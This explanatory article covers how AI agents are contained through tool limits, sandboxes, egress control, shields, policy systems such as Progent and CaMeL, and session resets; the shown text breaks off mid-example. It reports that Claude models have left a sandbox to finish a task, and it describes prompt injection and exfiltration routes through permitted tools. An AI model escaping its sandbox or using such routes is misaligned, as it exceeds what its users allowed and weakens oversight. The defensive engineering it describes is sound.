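# Containing AI systems through restricted actions and session resets

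## What does it mean to contain an AI system through its actions and its sessions?

Containment means limiting what an AI system can do by controlling the environment it runs in. A contained system may still make mistakes or pursue the wrong aim, but it can do harm only through the actions available to it, and it can carry a mistake forward only through records that last. Engineers can therefore restrict which actions the system can take at any moment, and they can end a session after a while and start the next one from a clean state. Both ideas come from computer security and are decades older than AI products that read mail, edit files and run programs for users.

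For example, a small-business manager might ask their AI agent each morning to sort a mailbox by filing the invoices and flagging anything that needs a reply.

### How text becomes an action

Such a product is built around a model, a large neural network that takes in text and produces text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so it learns nothing lasting from a morning spent on the mailbox. All the information it is given about a particular case must fit into its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an agent's context includes instructions, descriptions of tools, outside data and the message history.

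A model by itself can only produce text. To move an email, it needs a tool, which is an operation that ordinary software carries out when the model calls it. A programmer describes the tool to the model, giving its name and the format of its inputs. The harness is the software that supplies the model's context, offers it tools and carries out its calls. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as a loop that calls the model and routes the model's tool calls to the right infrastructure. An agent is a model that runs in this loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again.

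Suppose an invoice arrives from a printing firm. The harness puts the owner's instructions, the tool descriptions and the text of the email into the context window. The model then generates a short structured passage that names the "move message" tool and specifies the message and the folder. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The harness reads the passage, checks that its rules permit the call, and passes the request to the mail server, which moves the message. The harness then adds the server's reply to the context window, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary answer instead of another tool call.

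OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same sequence for its models. At each step, the application sends back the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the call's output. The model's continuity between steps thus depends on a record that other software keeps. This makes containment practical, because software can refuse every request before it takes effect, and whoever holds the record can delete it.

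Who can refuse a tool call depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. The developer of the mail agent can add any check before "move message" runs, but can restrict a web search only through the settings the provider offers.

### Limiting what the agent can do now

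The action space is the set of actions a system can take at a given moment. For the mail agent, these might be reading, labelling, moving and archiving. If the harness has no tool for deleting mail and refuses any call to one, badly misreading an email cannot lead the agent to delete mail through the harness. But removing an action does not prevent misuse of the remaining ones. The agent can still file a legal notice among the newsletters, where the owner finds it after the deadline.

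Tool names also don't always show what an agent can do. Even without a tool for sending messages, the mail agent could get mail out of the business if it can edit the mailbox's filing rules and one type of rule forwards mail to another address. Safety depends on the agent's reachable effects, meaning everything it can bring about by combining its permitted actions. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) inventoried one coding agent's tools and listed ten effects they could produce. With every tool named for an effect removed, five of the ten remained reachable through the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. This was one agent and a short list, so the proportion means little for other systems, but the mechanism is general because one all-purpose tool can stand in for many specific ones.

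Developers write these limits as an allowlist, which permits only the listed actions, or a denylist, which blocks only the listed actions. They also place the agent's work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks it can reach. Egress control, enforced outside the agent, restricts what may leave the sandbox and where it may go. If the mail agent has to run code to read an unusual attachment, the code can run in a sandbox that has no other files and allows no outgoing connections.

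Passwords need separate treatment because anyone who obtains one can act without the agent. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier Anthropic design in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the access credentials, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to obtain them. Anthropic then moved the credentials out of the code's reach. For custom tools, a proxy now fetches them from a vault and makes the outside call itself. The mail agent could use an account in the same way, without the password ever entering its sandbox.

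### Limiting what the agent can carry forward

A session is one continuous run of a deployed system, from a fresh start to its end. Persistent state is anything a session leaves behind that a later session can read or be affected by. A session reset ends one session and starts the next from a fixed clean state.

On Tuesday the mail agent misreads a joke and concludes that everything from the accountant is junk. If that conclusion exists only in the context window, Wednesday's session starts without it. A reset also removes one effect of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads steer it as if they came from its user. For example, a stranger's email might tell the agent to treat all later mail from that sender as approved. The reset clears that instruction from the context window, along with any plan the agent had begun to base on it.

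Ending the session does not undo what the agent did on Tuesday, however. The stranger's email is still in the mailbox, where Wednesday's session may read it again, and if the agent keeps notes on its owner's preferences, they may include the mistaken rule about the accountant. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes how an injection that lands in a memory file or shared folder loads again each time the agent starts. It also reports that the share of an agent's context that persists in this way keeps growing.

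The state that persists between sessions grows because customers want it to, and developers mostly regard forgetting as a defect. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that the core challenge of long-running agents is that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", and reported the company's method for carrying information from one session to the next. Any such method creates persistent state, so a developer who wants the protection of a reset has to give up some of the convenience or inspect what is carried over.

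*Scaling Managed Agents* uses "session" in a second sense, to mean the log of everything that happened. Anthropic stores this log outside the harness so that a new harness can pick up after a crash. Restarting from the log recovers from the crash without resetting anything. In reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by numerical reward, the counterpart of a session is an episode, a run over which the reward is added up before the environment restarts. Sessions occur when a system is in use rather than in training, and they need not be the same length as episodes.

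A restriction on actions applies equally however long an AI system has been running, but it does not stop small permitted steps from slowly accumulating. A session reset interrupts that accumulation, provided the steps leave nothing behind that a later session could use, but it does not prevent an action that is harmful the first time. Each limit also makes the other easier. For example, an agent that cannot write files has fewer places to leave notes for later sessions.

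### Containment, training and supervision

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training, one of the other ways to make an agent safer, mainly reduces the likelihood. Containment caps the damage if another safeguard fails. Without it, the potential damage would grow as agents gain abilities and access.

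Training and instructions shape what an agent "tends to do", in the account's words, so the agent will sometimes act differently. On a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over a hundred attempts. The second figure is more relevant to an agent that reads a mailbox, since anyone can write to it as often as they like.

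Supervision means watching what the agent does and stepping in. In the simplest form, the user has to approve each action. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved roughly 93% of such requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests accumulated. Most of the requests may well have deserved approval, so the percentage alone proves little. But a mailbox owner who has clicked "allow" two hundred times is a weak safeguard against a harmful request, and many owners could not judge a technical request even when paying attention.

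In practice the categories overlap. A harness that blocks every email until the owner approves it is enforcing a boundary, but whether that boundary works depends on how closely the owner pays attention.

The same account sorts the harms that an agent can cause by their source:

- **User misuse.** The person in charge directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The mailbox owner orders a mass deletion without understanding what it covers.
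- **Model misbehaviour.** The agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and reports that Claude models have left a sandbox in order to finish a task.
- **External attackers.** Someone outside reaches the agent through its tools, files or network connections, by prompt injection or by a conventional attack on the software around the model.

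Training against the second source may do little about the first, where the agent is doing what its user asked. A boundary in the environment applies whatever the cause. If the mail agent has no way to send mail, it cannot send any in response to a foolish order, a bad inference or a planted instruction. It also cannot send the owner's replies. Anthropic describes the same tradeoff in the throwaway container where its chat product runs code, which keeps both the possible damage and the most the agent can accomplish to a minimum.

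### Where the ideas come from

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use somebody else's program without the program passing the customer's data to its owner. Ordinary access controls do not solve this problem, because the program needs the data to do its job. A leak is also harder to notice than bad work, which gives the customer visibly wrong results. Lampson listed possible leaks, such as a file left where the owner can collect it or information encoded in the bill. He sorted the channels into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels that nobody intended for communication.

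Both limits already appear in Lampson's rules. A confined program "must be memoryless", unable to preserve information within itself from one call to the next. If a memoryless program is also totally isolated, meaning it calls no other program, it is confined. Lampson thought total isolation quite impractical, since even reading a file involves a call on the operating system. He proposed a weaker rule, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must itself be confined. The customer would also fix in advance what the bill and the covert channels could carry. Lampson thought the memory rule was easy to enforce on most systems of the day. It is still easy to enforce on a model with fixed weights, but for an agent with notes and a mailbox it is the harder of the two rules.

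Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) collected eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose was to limit the damage from accident or error, so it does not assume that the program is hostile. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, favors allowlists over denylists. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon complains about, while a mistake in a denylist tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

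Writers on advanced AI had a different worry about confinement, which was that the program might be cleverer than the people confining it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the Oracle AI, a system whose only action in the world is answering questions. That is about as small as an action space can get while the system remains useful. They found that even this system presented considerable challenges, and they criticised various methods of controlling it. One difficulty is that an agent that only advises the owner of a mailbox can still do harm if the owner follows bad advice.

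Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, turned the discussion towards working software. They graded containment by how much it hinders researchers. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes. Heavy containment involves severe handicaps, such as limiting the system's output to a few yes-or-no answers. The middle grade includes a measure close to a session reset. It prevents the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, which it could use to manipulate them.

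Every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years, so they recommended layering different kinds of barriers to keep a single flaw from defeating all of them. They also recommended tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when they detect signs of trouble. A tripwire that detects a failed escape attempt also keeps the AI from building on its progress over time.

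Babcock and his co-authors had in mind a human-level or superhuman AI being tested in a laboratory, unlike an assistant that takes in email from strangers. Others had argued that nobody could confine such a powerful system indefinitely, and they agreed that containment was "not a long-term solution". They wanted to use it to test AI systems while researchers developed more robust safety properties, including a disposition to let people find and correct the system's faults.

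## How does removing actions limit harm, and what can be guaranteed?

A developer can permanently remove an action, for example by giving the mail agent no tool for deleting messages. But many actions are dangerous only in some situations. The agent can safely archive a newsletter but not an unread court summons. Banning all archiving would make the agent nearly useless, so the formal work on this subject concerns rules that depend on the situation.

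Let A be the set of all actions the system could ever take. Let s be the current state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. In state s, the system may choose only from a safe set A_safe(s), a subset of A. Permanently removing an action means excluding it from A_safe(s) in every state.

An action that does no harm now can leave the system with no safe options later. An action therefore belongs in the safe set only if every state it could lead to is acceptable and offers at least one safe action. A system that starts in such a state and takes only safe actions will always have another safe action available until the episode ends.

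In practice, software has to check each action and may not always be able to determine whether it is safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes safe actions from the smaller set that a checking procedure can prove safe. The procedure may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one, so its errors can make the system less useful but not less safe. For example, an overcautious procedure could leave a self-driving car parked at the roadside forever.

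### Masking, replacement and projection

In reinforcement learning, engineers enforce a safe set in three main ways. Suppose an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, gives a probability of 0.5 to action x, 0.3 to y and 0.2 to z, and x is unsafe in the current state.

Masking removes x before the agent chooses and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. Here y rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 and z to 0.4. The agent's relative preferences among the safe actions stay the same.

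Replacement lets the agent choose an action, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. The substitute may be a random safe action, which in this example would give y a total probability of 0.55 and z 0.45. It may instead be a fixed fallback such as braking, which is often the only practical option when there is no time to work out the whole safe set.

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If a car's controller outputs a steering angle of 30 degrees and the safe limit is 20, the car steers at 20. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is natural for steering angles but not for a choice between archiving a message and forwarding it.

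Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone that moved in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each. No protected agent broke a safety rule during or after training, while unprotected agents still broke some after their performance had levelled off. On average, replacement earned more reward than masking or projection, and it did better still when the researchers penalised the agent each time the safety check intervened. Both tasks are small and have well-understood physics, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere. The absence of violations is more reliable because it follows from a proof, but it is guaranteed only where the proof's conditions hold.

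Projection gave the most trouble in practice. Small rounding errors sometimes prevented the software from finding a nearest safe action, and Krasowski and colleagues advise against the method unless a suitable mathematical formulation already exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) identifies another weakness. Projection replaces many different unsafe actions with the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward. In the steering example, requests for 21 and 90 degrees both become 20, so the agent can't tell from the reward that 90 was much further from safe than 21.

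### Computing a shield in advance

None of these methods explains how to find out which actions are safe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, gave a general procedure, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2018. Its product is a shield, a piece of software that either gives the agent a list of safe actions or corrects the agent's choice afterwards. The procedure has four steps:

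1. Engineers write a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Software turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule.
2. Engineers write an abstract model of the environment, which sets out what could happen after each action. It can ignore everything that has no bearing on safety, and it needs no probabilities.
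3. Software combines the rule and the model into a game. The environment makes any move the model allows, the system answers with an action, and the system loses if the rule is ever broken. The software then finds every state from which the system can avoid losing, whatever the environment does.
4. During use, the shield permits only the actions that keep the game within those winning states.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to solve the game by working backwards. The software starts with the set of states that break the rule. It adds every state from which the environment can force the system into that set, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The states outside the set are the winning ones.

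Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve while learning to save energy, but it isn't told how the energy used for heating depends on the water level. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

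The rule and the model combine into a game with 602 states. Its solution prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which as much as 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, so the level could reach 100 litres if the valve opened at 94. When the water gets low, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres, because a valve that closes has to stay closed for three seconds and the tank could lose 3 litres in that time, leaving 1.

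Opening the valve at 94 litres does no immediate harm, so an alarm that checked only the present level would allow it. Two seconds later, however, the level could be 98 litres, with another second of inflow still required. A shield prevents this because its calculation already includes everything that could follow from opening the valve.

The shield also forbids an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation that nothing could then prevent. Computing the tank's shield took less than a second, and shielded controllers found the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones. In a simulated driving task, a shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

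Training behind a shield does not make the learner itself safe. If the shield corrects each unsafe choice and the learner still receives the reward, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. Alshiekh and colleagues found no guarantee that punishing those choices would eliminate them either, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### What the guarantee rests on

The proof covers every sequence of events that the abstract model allows, and no others. If the inlet pipe could deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow the tank even though the shield worked as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game by counting any departure from the model as a win for the system, reasoning that a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model.

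The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that it can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that engineers must verify a machine's perception as well as its choice of actions. They also note that developers often weaken the safety rule to exclude accidents that others cause and the agent could not avoid.

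Sometimes no action is safe against everything that might happen. A delivery drone, for example, cannot rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically. Engineers can then set a limit on the probability of harm over a set number of steps. The shield permits an action if the agent could stay within that limit by acting carefully from then on.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, each offering a harmless action and a risky one that fails 10% of the time. The chance of failure over all four steps is limited to 10%. A shield that evaluates each step without counting earlier risks permits the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose only harmless actions afterwards. If the agent takes the risk at all four steps, its chance of failure is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Shields that count the risks already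 taken avoid this problem, but they tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

### From water tanks to agents with tools

An agent that reads mail and calls tools is harder to shield than a tank, because nobody can write a compact model of everything an office computer might do. Several research groups worked on this problem in 2026. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes policy checks on tool calls as part of the same tradition as shields. *MENTOR* (2026) presents a shield that blocks tool calls that violate a written procedures manual and advises the language model on what to do instead.

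The most explicit guarantee comes from Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*. They replace the agent's long transcript with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent can write files or is inside a protected folder. For each combination of facts, a filter lists the permitted types of tool call. The list always includes a call that stops the run and hands control to a person. Baheri and Wei then calculate the highest probability of irreversible harm that any model could cause within a fixed number of calls. With k calls left, that probability in state s is

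Vₖ(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The maximum is over the permitted calls a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from s to s′. V is 1 in any unsafe state and 0 after a halt. When no calls are left, V is also 0 in every other safe state. Any model behind the filter has to pick a permitted call, so it cannot do worse than the worst permitted call. A planted instruction can change which call the model picks, but it cannot add to the permitted calls. The developer can also switch to a new model without repeating the calculation.

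Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and assume the least favourable values consistent with those logs. Suppose a type of call has two possible results, one of them disastrous, and the filter covers 100 combinations of state and call. If the disaster never happened in 1,000 logged uses, their formula at 95% confidence still gives an upper bound of about 6% on its probability per call. After 100,000 uses without a disaster, the bound is about 0.6% per call, but for an agent free to repeat the call twenty times, the bound on the probability of at least one disaster is about 12%. A filter with a strict limit on risk would therefore have to forbid the call in that state, even though the logs show no disaster.

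The filter's caution kept a file-system sandbox safe even though the sandbox contained a hazard missing from the logs. A method that treated the logged frequencies as accurate certified the system as safe and then failed. Seven controllers, six of them built on language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs behind the filter.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The chosen facts must capture everything in the transcript that affects what a call will do. The engineer must also list every result a call could have, and a single omission breaks the guarantee, but the engineer doesn't need to know how likely each result is. The environment must respond the same way whichever model makes the call, which a file system does but a person answering emails may not. Halting must be safe, which is plausible for many office tasks but not for the water tank, where a valve left in either position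 could eventually cause a failure.

Some rules cannot be enforced by any check of this kind. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers an assistant that sends email and transfers money. Software can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total. It can also enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. Both rules require a record outside the agent that survives session resets. Otherwise, an assistant that restarted ten times a day could transfer the full daily limit after each restart.

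A check before each call cannot enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The payment is irreversible, and because the rule sets no deadline, there is never a point at which the confirmation has definitely failed to arrive. Blocking every payment would prevent violations, but it would also block payments that would have been confirmed.

To enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, software can check the address, but a fallible judge, such as another model, must decide whether the text contains personal data. A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate mail. Ray proves that no rule using the same information can avoid this tradeoff. Error rates measured on old emails may also fail to predict error rates in use, because an agent whose email has been blocked may write a different one.

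### Why names of actions mislead

All these guarantees assume that someone has correctly described what each action does. Developers often judge a tool by its name or by its effect in isolation, which can be misleading. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of one tool that reads database records and another that updates projects on the code-hosting service GitHub. Each tool passes inspection and each call fits its task, but used in sequence they carry sensitive records to an outside service. The system therefore has to block the combination while the agent is running.

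Takashita tested the difference between restricting actions by name and by effect in a trading application with an AI component that must never place orders. The application's existing safeguard searched one source file for names on a denylist. One of those names appeared nowhere in the program, and the functions that placed and sold orders were not on the list.

Takashita replaced the denylist, which searched a file for forbidden text, with a reachability check. A developer declares which sensitive functions each entry point to the program may use. Software then traces every chain of function calls from each entry point and reports any that reach an undeclared sensitive function. Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the application. The reachability check caught all eight, while the denylist caught only two, both with the forbidden text word for word in the file it searched. The six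 it missed included an order placed through an intermediate function and a direct change to the account ledger.

The test covered only eight holes, and Takashita wrote the application, the checker and the holes. The result shows why a search for names fails, but not how often a reachability check would succeed on other people's software. A reachability check also depends on its map of the program, much as a shield depends on its model of the environment, and it can miss dangerous routes if the map is incomplete. When the checker first ran on a second program, also by Takashita, it reported three entry points that could reach a dangerous capability. After Takashita repaired two blind spots in the analysis, it reported 11 out of 38.

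In Takashita's inventory of a coding agent's tools, half of the ten effects likewise remained possible after the removal of named tools. The inventory covered 143 tools, of which the agent could see 43 at the start of the session and the other 100 only after a search. The 43 visible tools could already produce all ten effects, so the hidden tools added none.

When Takashita removed every named tool for an effect but left the shell, the agent could still write files, start processes, reach the network, change the code repository and read secrets stored in its environment. It could no longer change outside services, publish, contact people, start other agents or schedule future work, because the shell had no account credentials for doing so. Removing only the shell eliminated just one effect, reading secrets, because other tools could produce the rest.

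Removing a tool can prevent an effect if the agent has no other way to cause it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined a Gemini agent whose planning mode disabled the shell. The remaining tools could still produce 76 of the outcomes in the audit, but not deletion.

Takashita's inventory covers only one session of one commercial product, and the agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions. Takashita did not test whether the tools could produce each effect in practice. The inventory also leaves out the permission system, which can refuse individual calls.

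### Harm through permitted actions

Even with a complete and accurate map of reachable effects, an agent can still do harm with the powers its owner wants it to have. Even a system that may only answer questions can give a damaging answer. If the owner of the mail agent lets it pay invoices up to a total of €500 a day, software can enforce that limit perfectly and the agent can still pay a fraudulent invoice for €450. Lowering the limit reduces the possible loss, but it also stops the agent from paying legitimate bills. A list of permitted actions cannot determine whether an invoice is genuine, because that takes judgement, as does deciding whether an email contains personal data.

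These limits also do not prevent harm from inaction. Under most of them, blocking a call or halting the agent counts as safe. But an agent that stops just before paying the firm's insurance premium leaves the firm uninsured without violating any limit on its actions.

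## How are the actions of deployed agents limited?

Most products lack a proof like the one for the water tank, so their developers put several barriers around the agent instead. Different software enforces each barrier, so a harmful call that gets past one may still be blocked by the next.

### From the tool list to the network

The innermost barrier is the list of tools that the harness offers the model. The harness has no code to carry out any other action. Developers can also offer a weaker version of a tool, such as one that reads a database but cannot change it. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy a read-only agent far more broadly than one that writes to a live system.

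An agent with only a few tools can still have wide powers if those tools include the shell, as Takashita's inventory showed, or control of the mouse. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click at given screen coordinates could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what the screen shows.

Per-call permissions restrict a tool by its inputs. Before carrying out a call, the harness checks it against a set of rules and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Tencent does this in its programming agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run shell commands. Approval for an edit expires when the session ends, while approval for a shell command can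 last as long as the project. A lasting approval saves the user time but covers later calls that nobody has reviewed, so CodeBuddy asks again if a command resembling an approved one looks suspicious.

The harness checks only the call itself, so if the call starts a program, the harness does not check which files that program opens. An operating-system sandbox can restrict this access. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file or a connection, and it can apply the sandbox's rules to any program the agent starts. The sandbox cannot protect files that the agent has permission to change. The sandboxed program also shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel may let the program escape the sandbox.

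A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. A program called the hypervisor keeps it separate from the real computer. In Anthropic's design for office work, two of the six isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent took full control of the system inside. But a virtual machine cannot protect a folder that the user shares with it. It also appears as a single opaque process to the security software that many companies run on their computers, so that software cannot monitor what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but these do not replace live monitoring.

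Egress control uses a proxy or firewall at the edge of the sandbox or virtual machine to check the destination of each connection. It usually cannot determine what a permitted destination will do with the data. For example, the mail agent has to reach the mail server, which can send a message to anyone. After losing data through an approved domain, Anthropic came to regard each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that destination.

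The outermost barrier keeps credentials away from the agent. In Anthropic's office product, passwords stay in the host's own store, and the virtual machine receives a token with reduced powers that lasts for one session. An administrator can cancel the token without affecting the user's own login. These limits make a stolen token less useful, but they do not stop the agent from misusing the access it legitimately has. Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with few rights gets it to use its greater ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can use the agent to approve payments, and the audit log looks normal because a trusted agent approved the payments.

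### Three designs from one company

Anthropic combines these barriers differently in three products. Its chat product, claude.ai, runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container, an isolated environment for running programs, and discards the container's files after each session. The container uses gVisor, software that stands between those programs and the server's kernel. The agent cannot access the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers isolated from each other. However, the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot work on the user's own files.

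Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's machine and needs access to the files there to be useful. It originally asked for approval before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox. Inside it, the agent can read files, but it can write only to its workspace and has no network access by default. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply these restrictions to each command, so a careless approval can let a command run without them.

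Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic does not expect its users to understand shell commands. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has shared. The user can make a folder read-only, allow changes but not deletions, or allow both.

At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so a failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved the locally installed tool servers, which connect the agent to other programs, to the host. They now run like any other software there, and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

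| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Container on Anthropic's servers | Sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
| What the code can reach | Files in the container | Readable files on the machine; writes only in the workspace; network blocked by default | Shared folders |
| Technical cost | Starting a container | Little delay | Starting a full virtual machine |
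| What the user must judge | Nothing | Shell commands | Which folders to share and which tools to add |

The table compares the damage each design would permit, not how often damage has occurred. Anthropic's rule for choosing a design is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent. A programmer can often tell what a shell command will delete, but an office worker usually can't, and so needs a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement.

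### Why approval is a weak limit

Even programmers proved unreliable supervisors. Claude Code's users showed signs of fatigue within weeks of its launch, and they approved 93% of permission requests, so developers can expect only limited protection from asking users to approve an agent's actions.

Suppose a user sees 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and refuses 70. A user who reads carefully could refuse all five, while one who refuses 70 at random has about a 70% chance of approving all five. Both approve 93% of requests, so we can't tell from the approval rate whether users are reading them. However, the decline in attention that Anthropic observed suggests that many are not.

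An agent can also try again in a different way. If a user has a 90% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others, the user has about a 65% chance of approving at least one out of ten. A kernel that blocks writes to a folder blocks the tenth attempt as reliably as the first.

The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Most prompts became unnecessary because a command that can write only to the workspace and has no network access needs less scrutiny. The 84% figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, but a user who sees fewer prompts has more time to read each one.

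Experienced users of Claude Code approve requests automatically about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is going astray if the user notices in time.

Anthropic has since automated some of the decisions with another model, which approves the commands it classifies as safe. The model blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

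Companies that still rely on human approval can measure how well it works. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Few rejections or very fast responses may mean people are approving everything.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

Approval would burden users less if rules settled most cases and a person decided only the exceptions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around this idea. A Progent policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow messages to one recipient only. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

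The right policy depends on the task, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list contained in an email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks the agent to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The language model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages.
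3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the language model proposes allowing messages to that name only.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

The planted instruction might also fool the language model that drafts the policy. Progent therefore checks every proposed change with an SMT solver, a program that answers logical questions about sets of conditions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed replacement. If

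A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, and Progent adopts it automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's action space can therefore stay the same or shrink, but never grow.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a user would have had few questions to answer. But these questions can be hard. In the example, the malicious instruction and the legitimate request to read mail and post to Slack both came by email, and the user has to tell them apart.

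With GPT-4o as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent, which maintained the agent's success on ordinary tasks. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the check on expansions blocked nothing and the result depended on how well the language model drafted the rules. When they kept the first policy unchanged throughout the task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

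On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Progent controls only tool calls, so it cannot stop an agent from giving its user harmful or misleading text. It also cannot stop an attack that needs no extra permissions, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee is only as good as the policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

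### CaMeL: permissions attached to data

A Progent rule can restrict who receives a message but does not track where the contents came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, attaches that information to the data. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between a privileged model, which plans the task without seeing outside material, and a quarantined model, which reads that material but has no tools.

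*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how the system handles a simple request. The user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a reminder to that address.
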